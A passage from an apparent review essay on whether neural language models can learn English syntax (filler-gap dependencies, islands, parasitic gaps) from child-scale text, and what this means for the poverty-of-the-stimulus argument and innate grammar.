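The networks may have done badly because they were trained on the wrong text, but researchers disagree on what the right text would be. Bazin and colleagues found that transcribed speech made up about 19 percent of the training text for the 2024 BabyLM winner and 58 percent for the following year's Strict-Small winner, whose training text included no speech to children. In Yang and colleagues' texts of 10 to 50 million words, about three-quarters is speech, but the share of speech to children falls from 40 to 18 percent as the text grows.

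None of these texts is obviously the closest to the language children hear. Adults read books to children, and sentences in books are often richer than those in conversation. Words on television probably teach less than words from a parent who is pointing at something. Among the Tsimane, an Indigenous people in Bolivia, adults speak very little directly to young children. CHILDES includes a lot of the children's own speech. Even the official BabyLM text had more toxic and hateful sentences than the text used to train some larger models, and Gul and colleagues released a cleaned version for 2026.

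For broad tests of grammar, the choice of text may not matter much. Bazin and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same type of network scored 61 percent on BLiMP after 4.3 million words of either CHILDES or Wikipedia. Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Qwenfant*, mention that some child-directed data even lowers scores. But an average can hide opposite effects. In Yang and colleagues' results, child-oriented text was better for "wanna" at every size, while Wikipedia was better for questions at every size, by roughly 5 to 9 points. (Their own summary lists questions among the rules for which child-oriented text was better, but their scores show the reverse.)

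Bazin and colleagues see the weak effect of speech as a sign that these networks learn differently from children, since a good model of a child should learn better in conditions closer to childhood. They may well be right, but this is not strong evidence, because the studies they compare also differ in network type and training length. A learner might also do equally well on two texts because both contain plenty of evidence for everyday grammar. Other attempts to imitate childhood have been just as disappointing. Training on simple sentences before complex ones has not consistently helped, and none of the BabyLM entries that learned from pictures as well as text beat the organisers' models.

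Repeated passes over the text are a clearer departure from childhood. A network that goes through 100 million words ten times processes a billion words, whereas a child hears most sentences once. Yang and colleagues' main experiments allowed more than 100 passes over the 10-million-word text, although training stopped early if a network was no longer improving. Children may replay some of what they hear in memory, but no one has a good estimate of how much. The networks' advantage from repetition makes their failure on questions more striking and their successes less directly comparable with a child's.

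A word limit also doesn't restrict where the words come from. Edman and Fraser's model was first in BabyLM's multilingual track when they submitted it, and its training text included material that a larger language model had summarised and translated. A tenth of Yang and colleagues' 10-million-word text is short stories written by AI. The models that wrote this material were trained on far more words than any child hears, and the sentences they wrote may pass on some of what they learned.

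## When a model fails, is the text or the learner at fault?

A network that fails to learn a rule may have had too little evidence, or it may have missed evidence that a different learner would have used. Its score looks the same either way. Researchers have tried to tell these explanations apart in a dispute about where question words such as "who" and "what" can go in a sentence. One group concluded that ordinary text holds enough evidence for many of the rules. Another group tested some of the same networks on harder sentences and concluded that a child-sized amount of text probably does not hold enough.

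### Fillers and gaps

In "I know who you talked with yesterday", the word "who" comes early, but listeners interpret it as the object of "with". Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty position after "with" the gap. In simple sentences, each requires the other:

| | Gap | No gap |
|---|---|---|
| Filler | I know who you talked with yesterday. | *I know who you talked with Mary yesterday. |
| No filler | *I know that you talked with yesterday. | I know that you talked with Mary yesterday. |

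If a model has learned this, changing "that" to "who" should make "yesterday" less surprising and "Mary" more surprising. With S for surprisal, the two effects are

gap effect = S(yesterday | who …) − S(yesterday | that …), which should be negative, and

no-gap effect = S(Mary | who …) − S(Mary | that …), which should be positive.

Subtracting the gap effect from the no-gap effect gives one number, which should be well above zero. Using four sentences instead of two helps control for word frequency. If "Mary" is rare, it is rare after both "who" and "that", so its rarity cancels out in the subtraction. *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?* (2018) introduced the test, and researchers still use it.

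### The case that text is enough

In *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability*, Wilcox, Futrell and Levy (2024) applied this test to four networks: an LSTM trained on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia, another trained on about a billion words of news, GPT-2 and GPT-3. All four had learned the basic dependency. In the news-trained LSTM, a filler made the word after a missing subject about 4 bits less surprising, or about 16 times as probable. The networks could also connect a filler to a gap several clauses away, although the effect weakened with distance.

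They then tested seven kinds of island. In "*I know what the actress bought the painting that depicted yesterday", for example, the gap after "depicted" is inside a relative clause. If a model has learned that a filler cannot belong to a gap there, switching "that" to "what" after "know" should make no difference, so both effects should shrink towards zero.

The effects were reliably smaller inside the island in 28 of 32 tests. The networks passed 42 of 64 tests on a stricter criterion, which required an effect to be statistically indistinguishable from zero or reversed. A small or inconsistent set of test sentences makes this criterion easier to pass, because noisy measurements are harder to distinguish from zero. The results were weakest for gaps inside subjects and for phrases like "*how expensive you bought a car".

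A network that lost track of everything in a complicated clause would also pass. To rule this out, Wilcox and colleagues checked whether a noun like "actress" still made "her" more likely than "his" inside most of the same islands. It did, so the networks were still carrying information into the island, and the weakening was specific to the link between filler and gap.

The Wikipedia LSTM, trained on roughly eight years' worth of language, passed 11 of its 16 stricter tests, and GPT-3 passed 9. Since neither model had any obvious built-in preference for human grammar, Wilcox and colleagues concluded that a general learner can acquire these islands from text, so the poverty of the stimulus argument fails for them.

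### When a second gap rescues the first

Lan and colleagues replied that knowing the islands is only part of knowing where gaps can go. Some gaps inside islands become acceptable when the sentence has another gap elsewhere. In "I know what the spy burned after reading last night", "what" is the object of both "burned" and "reading", leaving a gap after each verb. The gap after "reading" would normally be unacceptable, because "after reading" is an island. Linguists call it a parasitic gap because it depends on the gap after "burned".

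Lan and colleagues used a harder type, with the parasitic gap inside the subject, as in "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon." Adding "you" after "annoy" fills the second gap and makes the sentence ungrammatical.

Here "John's talking to" means the act of John talking to somebody, and the person he talks to is the one who will be annoyed. The other construction, across-the-board movement, involves phrases joined by "and". A gap in one of them usually requires a gap in the other:

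- I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon.
- *I know who John met recently and is going to annoy you soon.

They generated thousands of sentences of each type and tested seven models. The four small ones were an LSTM and a transformer trained on CHILDES, and another of each trained on Wikipedia. The other three were GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-J, trained on 8 to 402 billion tokens.

Most of the models did poorly when the comparison included only the two sentences with a filler. GPT-3 gave "soon" a higher probability than "you" in 41 percent of the parasitic-gap pairs and 72 percent of the across-the-board pairs. No other model got above 18 percent on parasitic gaps or 30 percent on across-the-board movement.

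These low scores are weaker evidence of failure than they look. Wilcox and colleagues point out that filling a position after "who" is not yet an error, because the gap may still come later. "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy you with" is grammatical, so even someone who knew the rule might expect the very common word "you" before "soon". The parasitic-gap sentences have a further problem because "I know who John's talking to" almost always means "who John is talking to". On that reading, there is no reason to expect "is going to annoy" next.

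The four-sentence comparison corrects for some of this, and nearly every model did better on it, but only GPT-3 and GPT-J did convincingly well. GPT-2 stayed below 80 percent, and the Wikipedia transformer got 57 percent on across-the-board movement and only 14 percent on parasitic gaps. A model that ignored the filler should score about 50 percent, so in most of the parasitic-gap cases the filler must have made a second gap less likely, relative to a filled position. One would expect this of a network that had learned to pair each filler with one gap, a rule that works for most sentences but not for parasitic gaps.

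Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock ask in *Exploring Gaps in the APS* (2025) whether the two groups reached different conclusions because they used different measures. The measures are closely related. Lan and colleagues test whether a model prefers a gap more strongly with a filler than without one, which is algebraically the same as testing whether the no-gap effect minus the gap effect is above zero. Looking at the two effects separately can still give a different impression, because one may be correct while a larger error in the other makes the difference negative.

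The bigger difference is what each group tested. A text could easily contain enough evidence to learn the ban on gaps in relative clauses but too little to learn parasitic gaps, so both sets of results could be right.

### Adding the missing sentences

Lan and colleagues recognised that the small networks' failures did not show that the text was at fault. So they ran the reverse of a removal experiment, retraining the Wikipedia transformer on the same text plus some sentences of the missing kinds. For each construction, they added 100 sentences with a filler and both gaps, such as "I know who John saw yesterday and kissed today", and 100 with neither filler nor gaps. The Wikipedia text has about 3 million sentences, so the additions for each construction came to roughly one sentence in 15,000.

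The test sentences were more complicated than the added ones, to make memorising less useful. One, for example, contains "and is going to claim that Patricia will hug today". The table shows the percentage of test sentences the transformer got right.

| Construction and comparison | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Parasitic gaps, two sentences | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| Parasitic gaps, four sentences | 14.4 | 65.5 |
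| Across-the-board, two sentences | 13.7 | 35.8 |
| Across-the-board, four sentences | 56.7 | 97.2 |

The results come from one training run, but gains of 40 and 51 points on the four-sentence comparison are probably too large to be luck. They show that the network could learn from such sentences when its training text included them.

It is less clear that the network learned anything about gaps inside islands. All the example sentences begin with "I know who John", and the sentences added for each construction pair "who" with a missing object and "that" with a filled one, which is the contrast the four-sentence comparison measures. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that a model could pass by treating "who" as a sign that "soon" is likely and "you" is unlikely anywhere in the sentence. Testing the retrained network on sentences with a different opening, or on islands that a second gap cannot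 rescue, would help rule this out.

### Does the gain put the blame on the text?

In a 2022 draft, Lan and colleagues suggested that the networks failed because the input was too poor, not because the networks were inadequate. In the published version, they tentatively claim only that the text was partly responsible.

The weaker claim is much easier to defend. Extra examples help most learners, including bad ones. If a slow student passes an exam after fifty more exercises, the original exercises may still have been enough for everyone else. The poverty of the stimulus is a claim about every learner without a bias towards human grammar, so the failure of one network cannot establish it. One such learner succeeding on the natural text would refute it.

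The network's failure supports a general conclusion about the text only if the network is neutral, can represent the rule, and uses the evidence about as well as any neutral learner could. Lan and colleagues defend the assumption of neutrality by pointing out that engineers have spent years adapting these networks to language, so any bias in the networks probably favours grammar. That is reasonable, though *Some thoughts on Lan et al. 2024* (2025), a post on a linguistics reading group's blog, asks how anyone would decide whether a language model is neutral. The assumption that the network learns well from the text is weaker, because Lan and colleagues themselves cite evidence that standard training prevents some networks from learning key patterns.

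Their own scores cast doubt on the third assumption. On the two-sentence comparison for parasitic gaps, the Wikipedia LSTM got 18 percent right and the transformer only 1.3 percent, after training on the same text. Adding the new sentences raised the transformer's score only to 5.3 percent, so switching to the LSTM made more difference. Both models scored very poorly, and the LSTM may just have been less biased toward words like "you". Still, the transformer's failure does not measure how much evidence Wikipedia contains.

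Researchers can respond to a failure by changing the text, changing the learner, or keeping the same kind of text and learner and making both much bigger. The results mean different things:

| Response to a failure | If it succeeds | If it still fails |
|---|---|---|
| Change the text, by adding examples | This learner needed more evidence than it had. A better one might not. | The learner is probably at fault, unless the examples were too few or misleading. |
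| Change the learner, but not the text | The text held enough evidence, unless the new learner had the answer built in. | The text looks poorer, but a third learner might succeed. |
| Change neither and add scale | This kind of learner can get there. The smaller text may still have been enough for a better one. | Either the learner cannot represent the rule or text of this kind hardly ever shows it. |

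Even adding direct examples to the training text has sometimes failed to help. Howitt, Nair and colleagues retrained the Wikipedia LSTM after adding 864 sentences to its text (*Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models*, 2024). Half were clefts, such as "It is these snacks that Mary bought today", and half were similar-looking sentences without a gap. Linguists think the same rule covers clefts, questions and topicalised sentences such as "These snacks, Mary bought today". But the added clefts did not help the network with topicalised sentences, and they made it worse at recognising islands in sentences like "These snacks are tough to buy."

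Howitt and colleagues then added 864 sentences to teach topicalisation, half of them direct examples. The network learned that a gap is less surprising after a filler, but not that a filled position should be more surprising after one. "The cheese" was still less surprising to the network in "The snacks, Mary bought the cheese last week" than in "In fact, Mary bought the cheese last week".

In Lan and colleagues' experiment, two hundred sentences were enough to transform one score, so it is hard to blame this failure entirely on a shortage of examples. The natural text also looks less poor, because a learner that treated all these constructions as one rule could apply what it learned from thousands of ordinary questions to the rare ones. This network seems to need separate evidence for each construction. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) cites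 a similar weakness in models trained on children's language.

Changing the learner has produced better results on islands, but with a complication. Wilcox and colleagues describe a learner, built by Pearl and Jon Sprouse in 2013, that tracks the phrases between a filler and its gap. For "Who does she think the gift was from?", it records the sequence of clauses and phrases that contain the gap, splits the sequence into overlapping groups of three, and multiplies the groups' probabilities. When those probabilities came from part of CHILDES, the learner's scores broadly matched people's judgments of islands.

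So a small amount of speech to children holds useful evidence about islands. But the learner received sentences with their grammatical structure already marked, so the result does not show how a child learns that structure. Yang and colleagues gave their networks similar information in grammar diagrams, but the diagrams did not improve the networks' scores on islands.

### What happens with more text

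Results for larger models suggest that at least some of these patterns can be learned from web-scale text. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Ziv, Lan and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on new versions of the parasitic-gap and across-the-board sentences. Seven, trained on between 8.6 million and 8 billion tokens, usually preferred the ungrammatical version. The exception was LLaMA-3.2-3b, trained on about 9 trillion tokens, which is more language than a child would encounter in 800,000 years.

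They found the same split on a third rule. English speakers accept "Who did you say loves Sue?" but reject "*Who did you say that loves Sue?", although "that" is usually optional. Children hear very little evidence for this rule. Ziv and colleagues cite a count of 11,308 utterances to children, only two of which had a question word that had moved out of a clause beginning with "that". In neither case was it the subject. A learner would have to notice that subjects never move out of these clauses, even though other question words hardly ever do either.

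Ziv and colleagues tested all three rules with the two-sentence comparison, so the smaller models' failures are weak evidence for the same reason as before. In the test of "that", for example, the model has to choose between a verb ("loves") and a name ("Sue"), which differ in much more than grammar. LLaMA's success is more informative because it came despite any such handicap.

In *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models*, Johnsen (2025) asked GPT-4 and the much larger LLaMA-3 405B to rate sentences from 1 to 5. GPT-4 was almost perfect on English parasitic gaps like "Which organization did you donate money to because you believed in?" On across-the-board movement, its ratings matched the expected ones for 83 percent of the English items and 29 percent of the Norwegian ones. The test had only 80 sets of sentences, and some of the expected ratings are debatable. For instance,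 Johnsen lists "Which organization did you donate money to because you believed in it?" as ungrammatical in the design, but says in the discussion of the results that such sentences are generally fine.

Johnsen takes these results as evidence that models can learn grammatical structure from text alone. But both models had gone through post-training, so it is hard to attribute the results to text alone. Asking a chatbot for a rating is also a different test from measuring its surprisal. GPT-3's scores have a similar problem, because the version Lan and colleagues used had received further training on selected examples. Ziv and colleagues add that recent versions of ChatGPT seem to handle the rule about "that", but that the models' training text may include linguistics papers that explain the rule and mark the ungrammatical sentences.

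## Does a model's success refute innate grammar?

Language models trained on enough text can turn "The man who is tall is happy" into the correct question without being given the rule in advance. The psychologist Steven Piantadosi considers this decisive evidence against Chomsky, but many linguists think it settles very little because no child hears that much language.

### The claim and the replies

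Linguists in Chomsky's tradition have long held that a learner needs built-in constraints, such as those on islands and binding. In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, Piantadosi (2024) points out that language models start with none of these constraints and argues that they still capture nearly all the key phenomena. Piantadosi concludes that the models "essentially lay this issue to rest". In a draft circulated in 2023, Piantadosi claimed that their success undermines "virtually every strong claim for the innateness of language".

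Chomsky once objected that a child cannot learn the values of a billion parameters in a childhood of 100 million seconds, or about three years. Piantadosi replies that a single sentence can shift millions of parameters, so a learner doesn't set them one at a time. The objection would also rule out learning in the brain, which has about 80 billion neurons with thousands of connections each. Genes cannot specify all those connections either, because the human genome has only 3 billion base pairs.

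Piantadosi concedes that the models' training sets are at least a few thousand times larger than a child's input, and that it will be important to see how they do with less. He predicts that small changes to the networks will let them learn from less, because they probably use most of the extra text to learn meaning and facts about the world rather than syntax. Results from child-scale text have so far supported this for everyday grammar but not for the question rule, on which Yang and colleagues' networks scored close to chance after training on up to 100 million words.

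Kodner and colleagues argue that the central problem is the difference in data between language models and children. Children become fluent on at most about 10 million words a year, and how they do so is the mystery Chomsky originally identified. Kodner and colleagues compare language models to aeroplanes, from which we learn little about how birds fly. The comparison is fair, but it also slightly helps the other side, because one working aeroplane is enough to refute the claim that flight requires feathers.

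Kodner and colleagues also deny that the networks are blank slates. They cite an experiment in which networks were trained on a small dataset that fitted both a rule about structure and a rule about word order. Transformers, and LSTMs with an attention mechanism, apparently learned the structural rule, while LSTMs without attention learned the word-order rule. Since the data were the same, the difference must have come from the design of the networks. Kodner and colleagues then ask what the improvements Piantadosi hopes for could be, "if not some form of the Universal Grammar", Chomsky's name for the innate part of our knowledge of language.

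Piantadosi answers that every learner has some biases, and that the dispute is over whether they are innate, specific to language, and of the kind Chomsky described. This seems right. If any useful preference counted as Universal Grammar, no result could refute it. Piantadosi is less convincing on how much data a learner needs. In principle, each yes/no fact can halve the number of remaining hypotheses, so twenty facts can pick out one hypothesis from a million. But only facts that distinguish between the hypotheses do this, and the poverty of the stimulus argument is about how rare those facts are.

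Ziv and colleagues, including Roni Katzir, who wrote an early reply to Piantadosi, object to treating a language model as a theory of the human mind at all. People struggle with "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died", but can accept it given time to work it out. Linguists explain this by distinguishing what speakers know from the limited memory they use to apply it. Speakers can also judge whether a sentence is grammatical separately from how likely it is. Ziv and colleagues see no clear counterpart to either distinction in language models, and no reason to think that more time would help them. The point about time is weaker now that newer chatbots can write out intermediate steps before answering, but that ability doesn't make them models of human memory.

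These are good reasons not to replace linguistics with a language model, but they have little bearing on whether a rule can be learned. A model's success in learning a rule can show that text contains the evidence for it, even if the model resembles a person in no other way.

### What a success would have to show

For any one rule, the traditional argument comes down to this claim:

*No learner that lacks innate knowledge of grammar can learn this rule from what a child hears.*

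A single model would refute innate grammar if it learned the rule, started without innate knowledge of grammar, and had no more useful evidence than a child. A model trained on the web fails the last condition, because even GPT-3's training text would take a child about 10,300 years to hear.

Such a model can still refute a broader claim. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) distinguish the poverty of the stimulus from the view that syntax cannot be learned from data even in principle. Large models challenge the claim that syntax is unlearnable, but they do not directly challenge the poverty of the stimulus. Piantadosi tends to conflate the two, somewhat understandably, since textbooks have presented the impossibility of learning as something mathematicians had proved.

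Alex Warstadt and Samuel Bowman took a middle position in 2022. If a model with no advantage over a child learns a rule, a learner can acquire that rule without the supposed innate knowledge. The model's failure would show little, because a better model might succeed. Piantadosi reasons the same way and calls current models a lower bound on what is possible.

The condition about advantages is hard to meet in practice. A network may go through its text many times, and it gets words already separated, while a child has to find them in a stream of sound. But a child can see what people are talking about and ask them questions. A success is most convincing when the model is clearly worse off than the child in every way that could matter for the rule. If many different learners kept failing on good child-scale text, it would become harder to believe that the text was sufficient.

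The table sets out which part of the argument each kind of result affects.

| Result | What it challenges or supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Adults often say the decisive sentences to children | Challenges the premise that the child's data fit both rules | Whether there are enough examples |
| Children break the rule for years, as with "wanna" | Challenges the premise that they know it early | How adults come to know it |
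| A model learns the rule from web-scale text | Challenges the claim that no general learner could get it from text | Whether a child's text is enough |
| A model without grammatical biases learns it from child-scale text | Challenges the step from thin data to innate grammar | Whether children learn it the same way |
| A model fails on child-scale text | Gives weak support to that step | Whether another learner would succeed |

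Even the fourth result would show only that children could manage without innate knowledge of grammar. That would remove one reason for believing they have it, but they could still be born with it.

### Norm, Claudette and their critics

Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, argue that linguists and the builders of language models should cooperate. They imagine a lunch in 1968 between Norm, who studies the hidden structure of language, and Claudette, who wants to build a machine that talks. By 2025 Claudette has built it, with no obvious help from Norm's theories. Futrell and Mahowald treat language models as model systems, simplified cases that scientists can take apart and experiment on, as biologists do with fruit flies. They reject both the view that the machine is irrelevant to Norm's work and the view that it makes his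 work worthless.

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with 25 commentaries. Futrell and Mahowald quote and answer them in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026). Katherine Howitt and Jeffrey Lidz found the article's middle ground less than sincere and said it aligns "aggressively" with people who think models make linguistic theory obsolete. Jonathan Rawski and Jeffrey Heinz wrote that Claudette is inviting Norm to dinner "and Norm is on the menu." Johan Bolhuis and colleagues went furthest and called language models "useless for linguistics", arguing that they are probabilistic and learn from strings of words, whereas the human mind builds hierarchical structures.

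By contrast, Lupyan (2025) argues in *Large language models have learned to use language* that researchers should accept that the models have learned to do this, and that accepting it may mean giving up some long-held ideas about how to evaluate knowledge of language.

Futrell and Mahowald's best reply to Bolhuis and colleagues is that a learner that receives only strings need not represent only strings, just as a child who receives only sound does not learn only about sound. A grammar can also be both probabilistic and hierarchical. They cite an experiment in which models with a more realistic training goal learned the structural rule for questions. Earlier networks had learned a rule about word order from the same data. This shows that a network can learn the right rule from the data, though its preference for that rule may come partly from its design.

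Other critics test the models' knowledge of grammar by asking about it directly. Elliot Murphy and colleagues told chatbots to pretend that "glart" could mean a group of alien creatures or the act of pleasing, and then asked whether "Glarts glarts glart glart glarts" was grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald, both linguists, deliberately picked this item as the oddest, and they were not sure of the answer themselves. Still, a question that linguists can't confidently answer is a poor measure of whether somebody has learned English.

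Philip Resnik's commentary is harder to answer. He doubts that language models are useful as models of human cognition at any level, whether the task being solved, the method or the physical machinery. Futrell and Mahowald reply that different systems sometimes arrive at similar solutions, and that studying a model can give researchers ideas about what to look for in the brain. This reply defends the models as a source of hypotheses, but researchers still have to check each hypothesis in people.

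### Does pretraining stand in for evolution?

A child may need less text than a model because evolution has already prepared the child's brain for language. In *The Darwinian mind of the machine*, the linguists van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro argue that pretraining resembles evolution more than it resembles a child's learning. They distinguish learning, which depends wholly on outside experience, from maturation, in which an inborn plan unfolds and experience only triggers it, and from evolution, which works through blind variation and selection over many generations. Chomsky's followers think children acquire grammar through maturation. If pretraining is a form of evolution, a model's success shows that a very long search can arrive at grammar, but it doesn't show how a child does so.

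To show the scale, they say that a person would need 2,855 years of continuous reading to get through GPT-3's training text, a figure they got by asking ChatGPT. It is about right for 300 billion words at 200 words a minute, day and night. (The figure of 10,300 years assumes a smaller text, but also a child's much slower rate of hearing words.)

The comparison with evolution is weak in its details. Mutations arise regardless of whether they help, while the training program calculates which way to move each of the network's internal numbers. Training also adjusts a single network rather than selecting among a population. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro stretch the meaning of "mutation" considerably when they count each adjustment as a small one.

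Evolution can also pass on far less information than pretraining can. Each base pair can carry two bits, so the human genome holds at most about 750 megabytes, which must cover the rest of the body as well as language. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, which take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than 400 times as much. Evolution cannot have given children the facts of English, since a baby can learn any language. A pretrained model has learned English vocabulary and rules along with whatever all languages share, and its performance in English does not show which of its knowledge is specific to English.

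Still, van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro's main conclusion doesn't depend on the word "evolution". A process that uses thousands of years of text doesn't show what a child can do in five years.

Someone on Piantadosi's side might use the same analogy to defend the models' need for so much data, saying that pretraining has to make up for a head start that children inherit. But anyone who says this grants that children start with something valuable, which is most of what Chomsky's side wants. The two sides would still disagree about whether the inheritance is specific to grammar. Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, proposes that brains are built from the start to model the world and choose actions. This ability comes before language, and even mice, which have no grammar, have a version of it. It is part of why children learn language so quickly.

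Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro suggest testing their view by teaching a trained model a language that was not in its training text. If training has given the model something like Universal Grammar, it should learn a real human language from little data but struggle to learn an invented one that breaks the principles all human languages follow.

### Languages that nobody speaks

The case for innate grammar has always rested on what languages have in common, as well as on the limited data children receive. Many conceivable rules, such as putting a marker exactly three words after every verb, seem to occur in no human language. Linguists call invented languages with such rules impossible languages. Chomsky complains that a language model would learn those rules too, and compares it to a physicist who offers "Anything goes" as a theory of everything.

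Piantadosi finds it ironic that linguists used to say learning could not work and now object that it works too well. But the two objections are consistent, because a learner with no preference for human-like rules has more alternatives to rule out. One would expect such a learner both to need more data and to be able to learn languages that people never speak.

In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Julie Kallini and colleagues tested whether language models have no such preference. As Ziv and colleagues describe the experiment, Kallini's team trained GPT-2 on an English text and on altered versions of it, each following a rule that no known language has. The team measured difficulty by perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average surprisal in bits. A perplexity of 50 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely words. Ordinary English was easier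 for GPT-2 than the altered versions.

This is more informative than it may seem. If a rule reorders the words of a sentence in a way that can be undone, each altered sentence is exactly as probable as its original:

−log P(altered sentence) = −log P(original sentence)

A perfect predictor would therefore find the two texts equally hard, and any lasting difference must come from the preferences of the network. (A random shuffle that cannot be undone is another matter, because it destroys information and makes the text harder for everyone.)

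Ziv and colleagues repeated the test in more languages. They trained a small transformer for two days on about 90 million tokens of Wikipedia in each of English, Italian, Russian and Hebrew. The examples below use "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", Chomsky's famous example of a grammatical but meaningless sentence.

| Altered rule | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse everything after a random, marked point | Colorless green furiously sleep ideas | Harder than the original in English, Italian and Russian |
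| Reverse the whole sentence | Furiously sleep ideas green colorless | Reversed Italian, Russian and Hebrew were easier than normal English |
| Swap the first and third words | Ideas green colorless sleep furiously | Easier than the original in all four languages |
| Put a marker three words after each verb, not directly after it | They were sleeping next to the *v* colorless green ideas | Altered Italian and Russian were easier than English with the marker directly after the verb |

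The researchers conclude that the network does not separate possible from impossible languages, so its preferences cannot explain why human languages are the way they are. They call this inference weak, and it is even weaker for comparisons between languages, because English and Russian Wikipedia contain different articles. The researchers also kept only the 50,000 most common words in each language and replaced all others with one placeholder. Russian nouns and verbs have many more forms than English ones, so more Russian words probably became placeholders. Placeholders are easy to predict, which may be why reversed Russian looked easy.

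Comparing each language with its own altered version avoids this problem. In that comparison, the only clear evidence against Kallini and colleagues is that the swap made text easier to predict in four languages. This is strange, because moving two words should not make prediction easier in even one language. Ziv and colleagues also report that the validation sets, the held-out text on which they measured perplexity, were 20 percent larger for the swapped versions than for the originals in every language. A swap adds no words, so something else may have differed between the two conditions.

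The results that support Kallini and colleagues also need careful interpretation. When part of each sentence runs backwards, the network has to learn two word orders from the data it would normally have for one, which might be harder for any learner, with or without a human-like bias. The marker three words after the verb is also further from the verb than the marker it is compared with, so a general preference for nearby words could explain the difference. A better test would compare a marker placed by counting words with one placed at the end of a phrase, at the same average distance from the verb.

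It is also uncertain which languages are impossible for people. Piantadosi argues that nobody has established this, and cites an estimate that confirming a universal would take around 500 historically independent languages, probably more than exist. Many proposed universals have turned out to have exceptions. Ziv and colleagues object that reversed sentences are far from the patterns linguists normally try to explain. Backwards English could be hard for a network to learn even if the network learned a language without islands just as easily as one with them.

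Even a small preference might be enough to shape languages. Each generation learns from the one before, so a pattern that is slightly easier to learn can spread until nearly every language has it. Piantadosi points to this possibility, as do Ziv and colleagues. If it is right, a universal could come from a weak and quite general bias, and a child could still be able to learn a language that breaks the universal.

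## What does web-scale text teach, and what does it leave unlearned?

Networks learn most of the grammar that standard tests measure from their first 100 million words. They learn facts, common sense, some of the harder rules of grammar and the meanings of rare constructions from the billions of words after that. Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues worked out much of this by 2021 in *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* Rogers's point that RoBERTa still struggled with islands after 30 billion tokens comes from their experiment.

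### From a million words to 30 billion

They compared RoBERTa, trained on about 30 billion words, with twelve similar networks trained on less: three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They tested grammar with BLiMP. To see what else each network had learned, they froze it and trained a small classifier to read features such as a word's part of speech from its internal activity. They also had the networks fill in missing facts, and trained them further on language-understanding tasks such as answering questions about short passages.

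| What they tested | When networks learned it |
|---|---|
| Agreement ("the dogs are") | Almost entirely between 1 and 10 million words |
| Parts of speech and phrase structure | 90% of the improvement by about 10 million words |
| Question words and islands | 90% of the improvement between 1 and 100 million words |
| Quantifiers such as "at least" | Never effectively learned |
| Facts about the world | Fastest after 100 million words, and mostly still improving at 30 billion |
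| Pronouns that take common sense to interpret | Mainly between 1 and 30 billion words |
| Language-understanding tasks | Mostly fastest after 1 billion words, and nearly all still improving at 30 billion |

With 100 million words, the networks came within 9 points of people on BLiMP. Three hundred times as much text added only 6 more.

The percentages in the table come from a curve that Zhang and colleagues fitted to each set of scores:

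P(*n*) = P∞ − (P∞ − P₀) × e^(−α*n*^β)

P₀ is the score before any training, P∞ is the level the curve approaches as the number of words *n* grows, and α and β set how early and how steeply it rises. "90% of the improvement" means 90 percent of the way from P₀ to P∞. Because P∞ can be well below a perfect score, a network can finish learning in this sense and still be bad at the task.

English speakers accept "Nobody ate more than two cookies" and reject "*Nobody ate at least two cookies", but even RoBERTa never learned to handle quantifier contrasts like this one reliably. "More than" and "at least" are everyday phrases, so a shortage of examples was probably not the problem. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the contrast may depend on knowledge of how people use such phrases, which is hard to learn from text.

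The late gains are harder to attribute to the amount of text alone. The smaller training sets came from Wikipedia and self-published books, while RoBERTa's also included news and web pages, which may contain facts that Wikipedia and the books lack.

### Harder grammar

More text has helped models with the rules linguists argue about, though unevenly. Yang and colleagues ran GPT-2 on PoSH-Bench, their test of four such rules. GPT-2 has the same design as the transformers they trained on 100 million words, but it was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, or billions of words. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

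| Rule | 100 million words, child-oriented | 100 million words, Wikipedia | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 81.5 | 77.5 | 95.1 |
| Questions | 51.9 | 60.4 | 78.7 |
| Binding | 73.1 | 60.7 | 77.5 |
| "Wanna" | 92.1 | 65.7 | 43.6 |

The result for questions matters most, because the smaller networks had not improved at all between 10 and 100 million words. If a model guesses whenever it hasn't learned the answer, a score of 51.9 percent means it has learned about 4 percent of the answers, and a score of 78.7 percent means it has learned about 57 percent. So a network of this design can learn much of the rule with enough text. Nobody filtered GPT-2's training text, so the model could have learned from direct examples, indirect evidence or both.

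GPT-2 improved less on binding, scoring only about 4 points higher than the transformers trained on child-oriented text. The island score doesn't quite contradict the earlier RoBERTa finding, because networks generally do better on PoSH-Bench's island pairs than on BLiMP's. "Wanna" is the exception to the overall improvement, though GPT-2 scored almost perfectly on Noh and Song's test of the same rule.

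GPT-5.4 scored above 90 percent on all nine types of pair and above 95 percent on seven of them. Yang and colleagues ran it partly to check that their test was sound. They had also used GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, alongside native speakers, to spot unnatural phrases in the test sentences. This screening may have made the test slightly easier for language models, but it probably explains at most a small part of the gap between 52 and 90 percent. Leading models can tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in the classic cases.

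### The form and meaning of "let alone"

A construction is a grammatical pattern paired with a meaning or use, and many are rare. "Let alone", as in "He doesn't like shrimp, let alone squid", occurs about three times in a million words. It normally needs a negative and can't join two full clauses the way "and" can. It also implies that the second item is further along some scale than the first, so he must like squid even less than shrimp.

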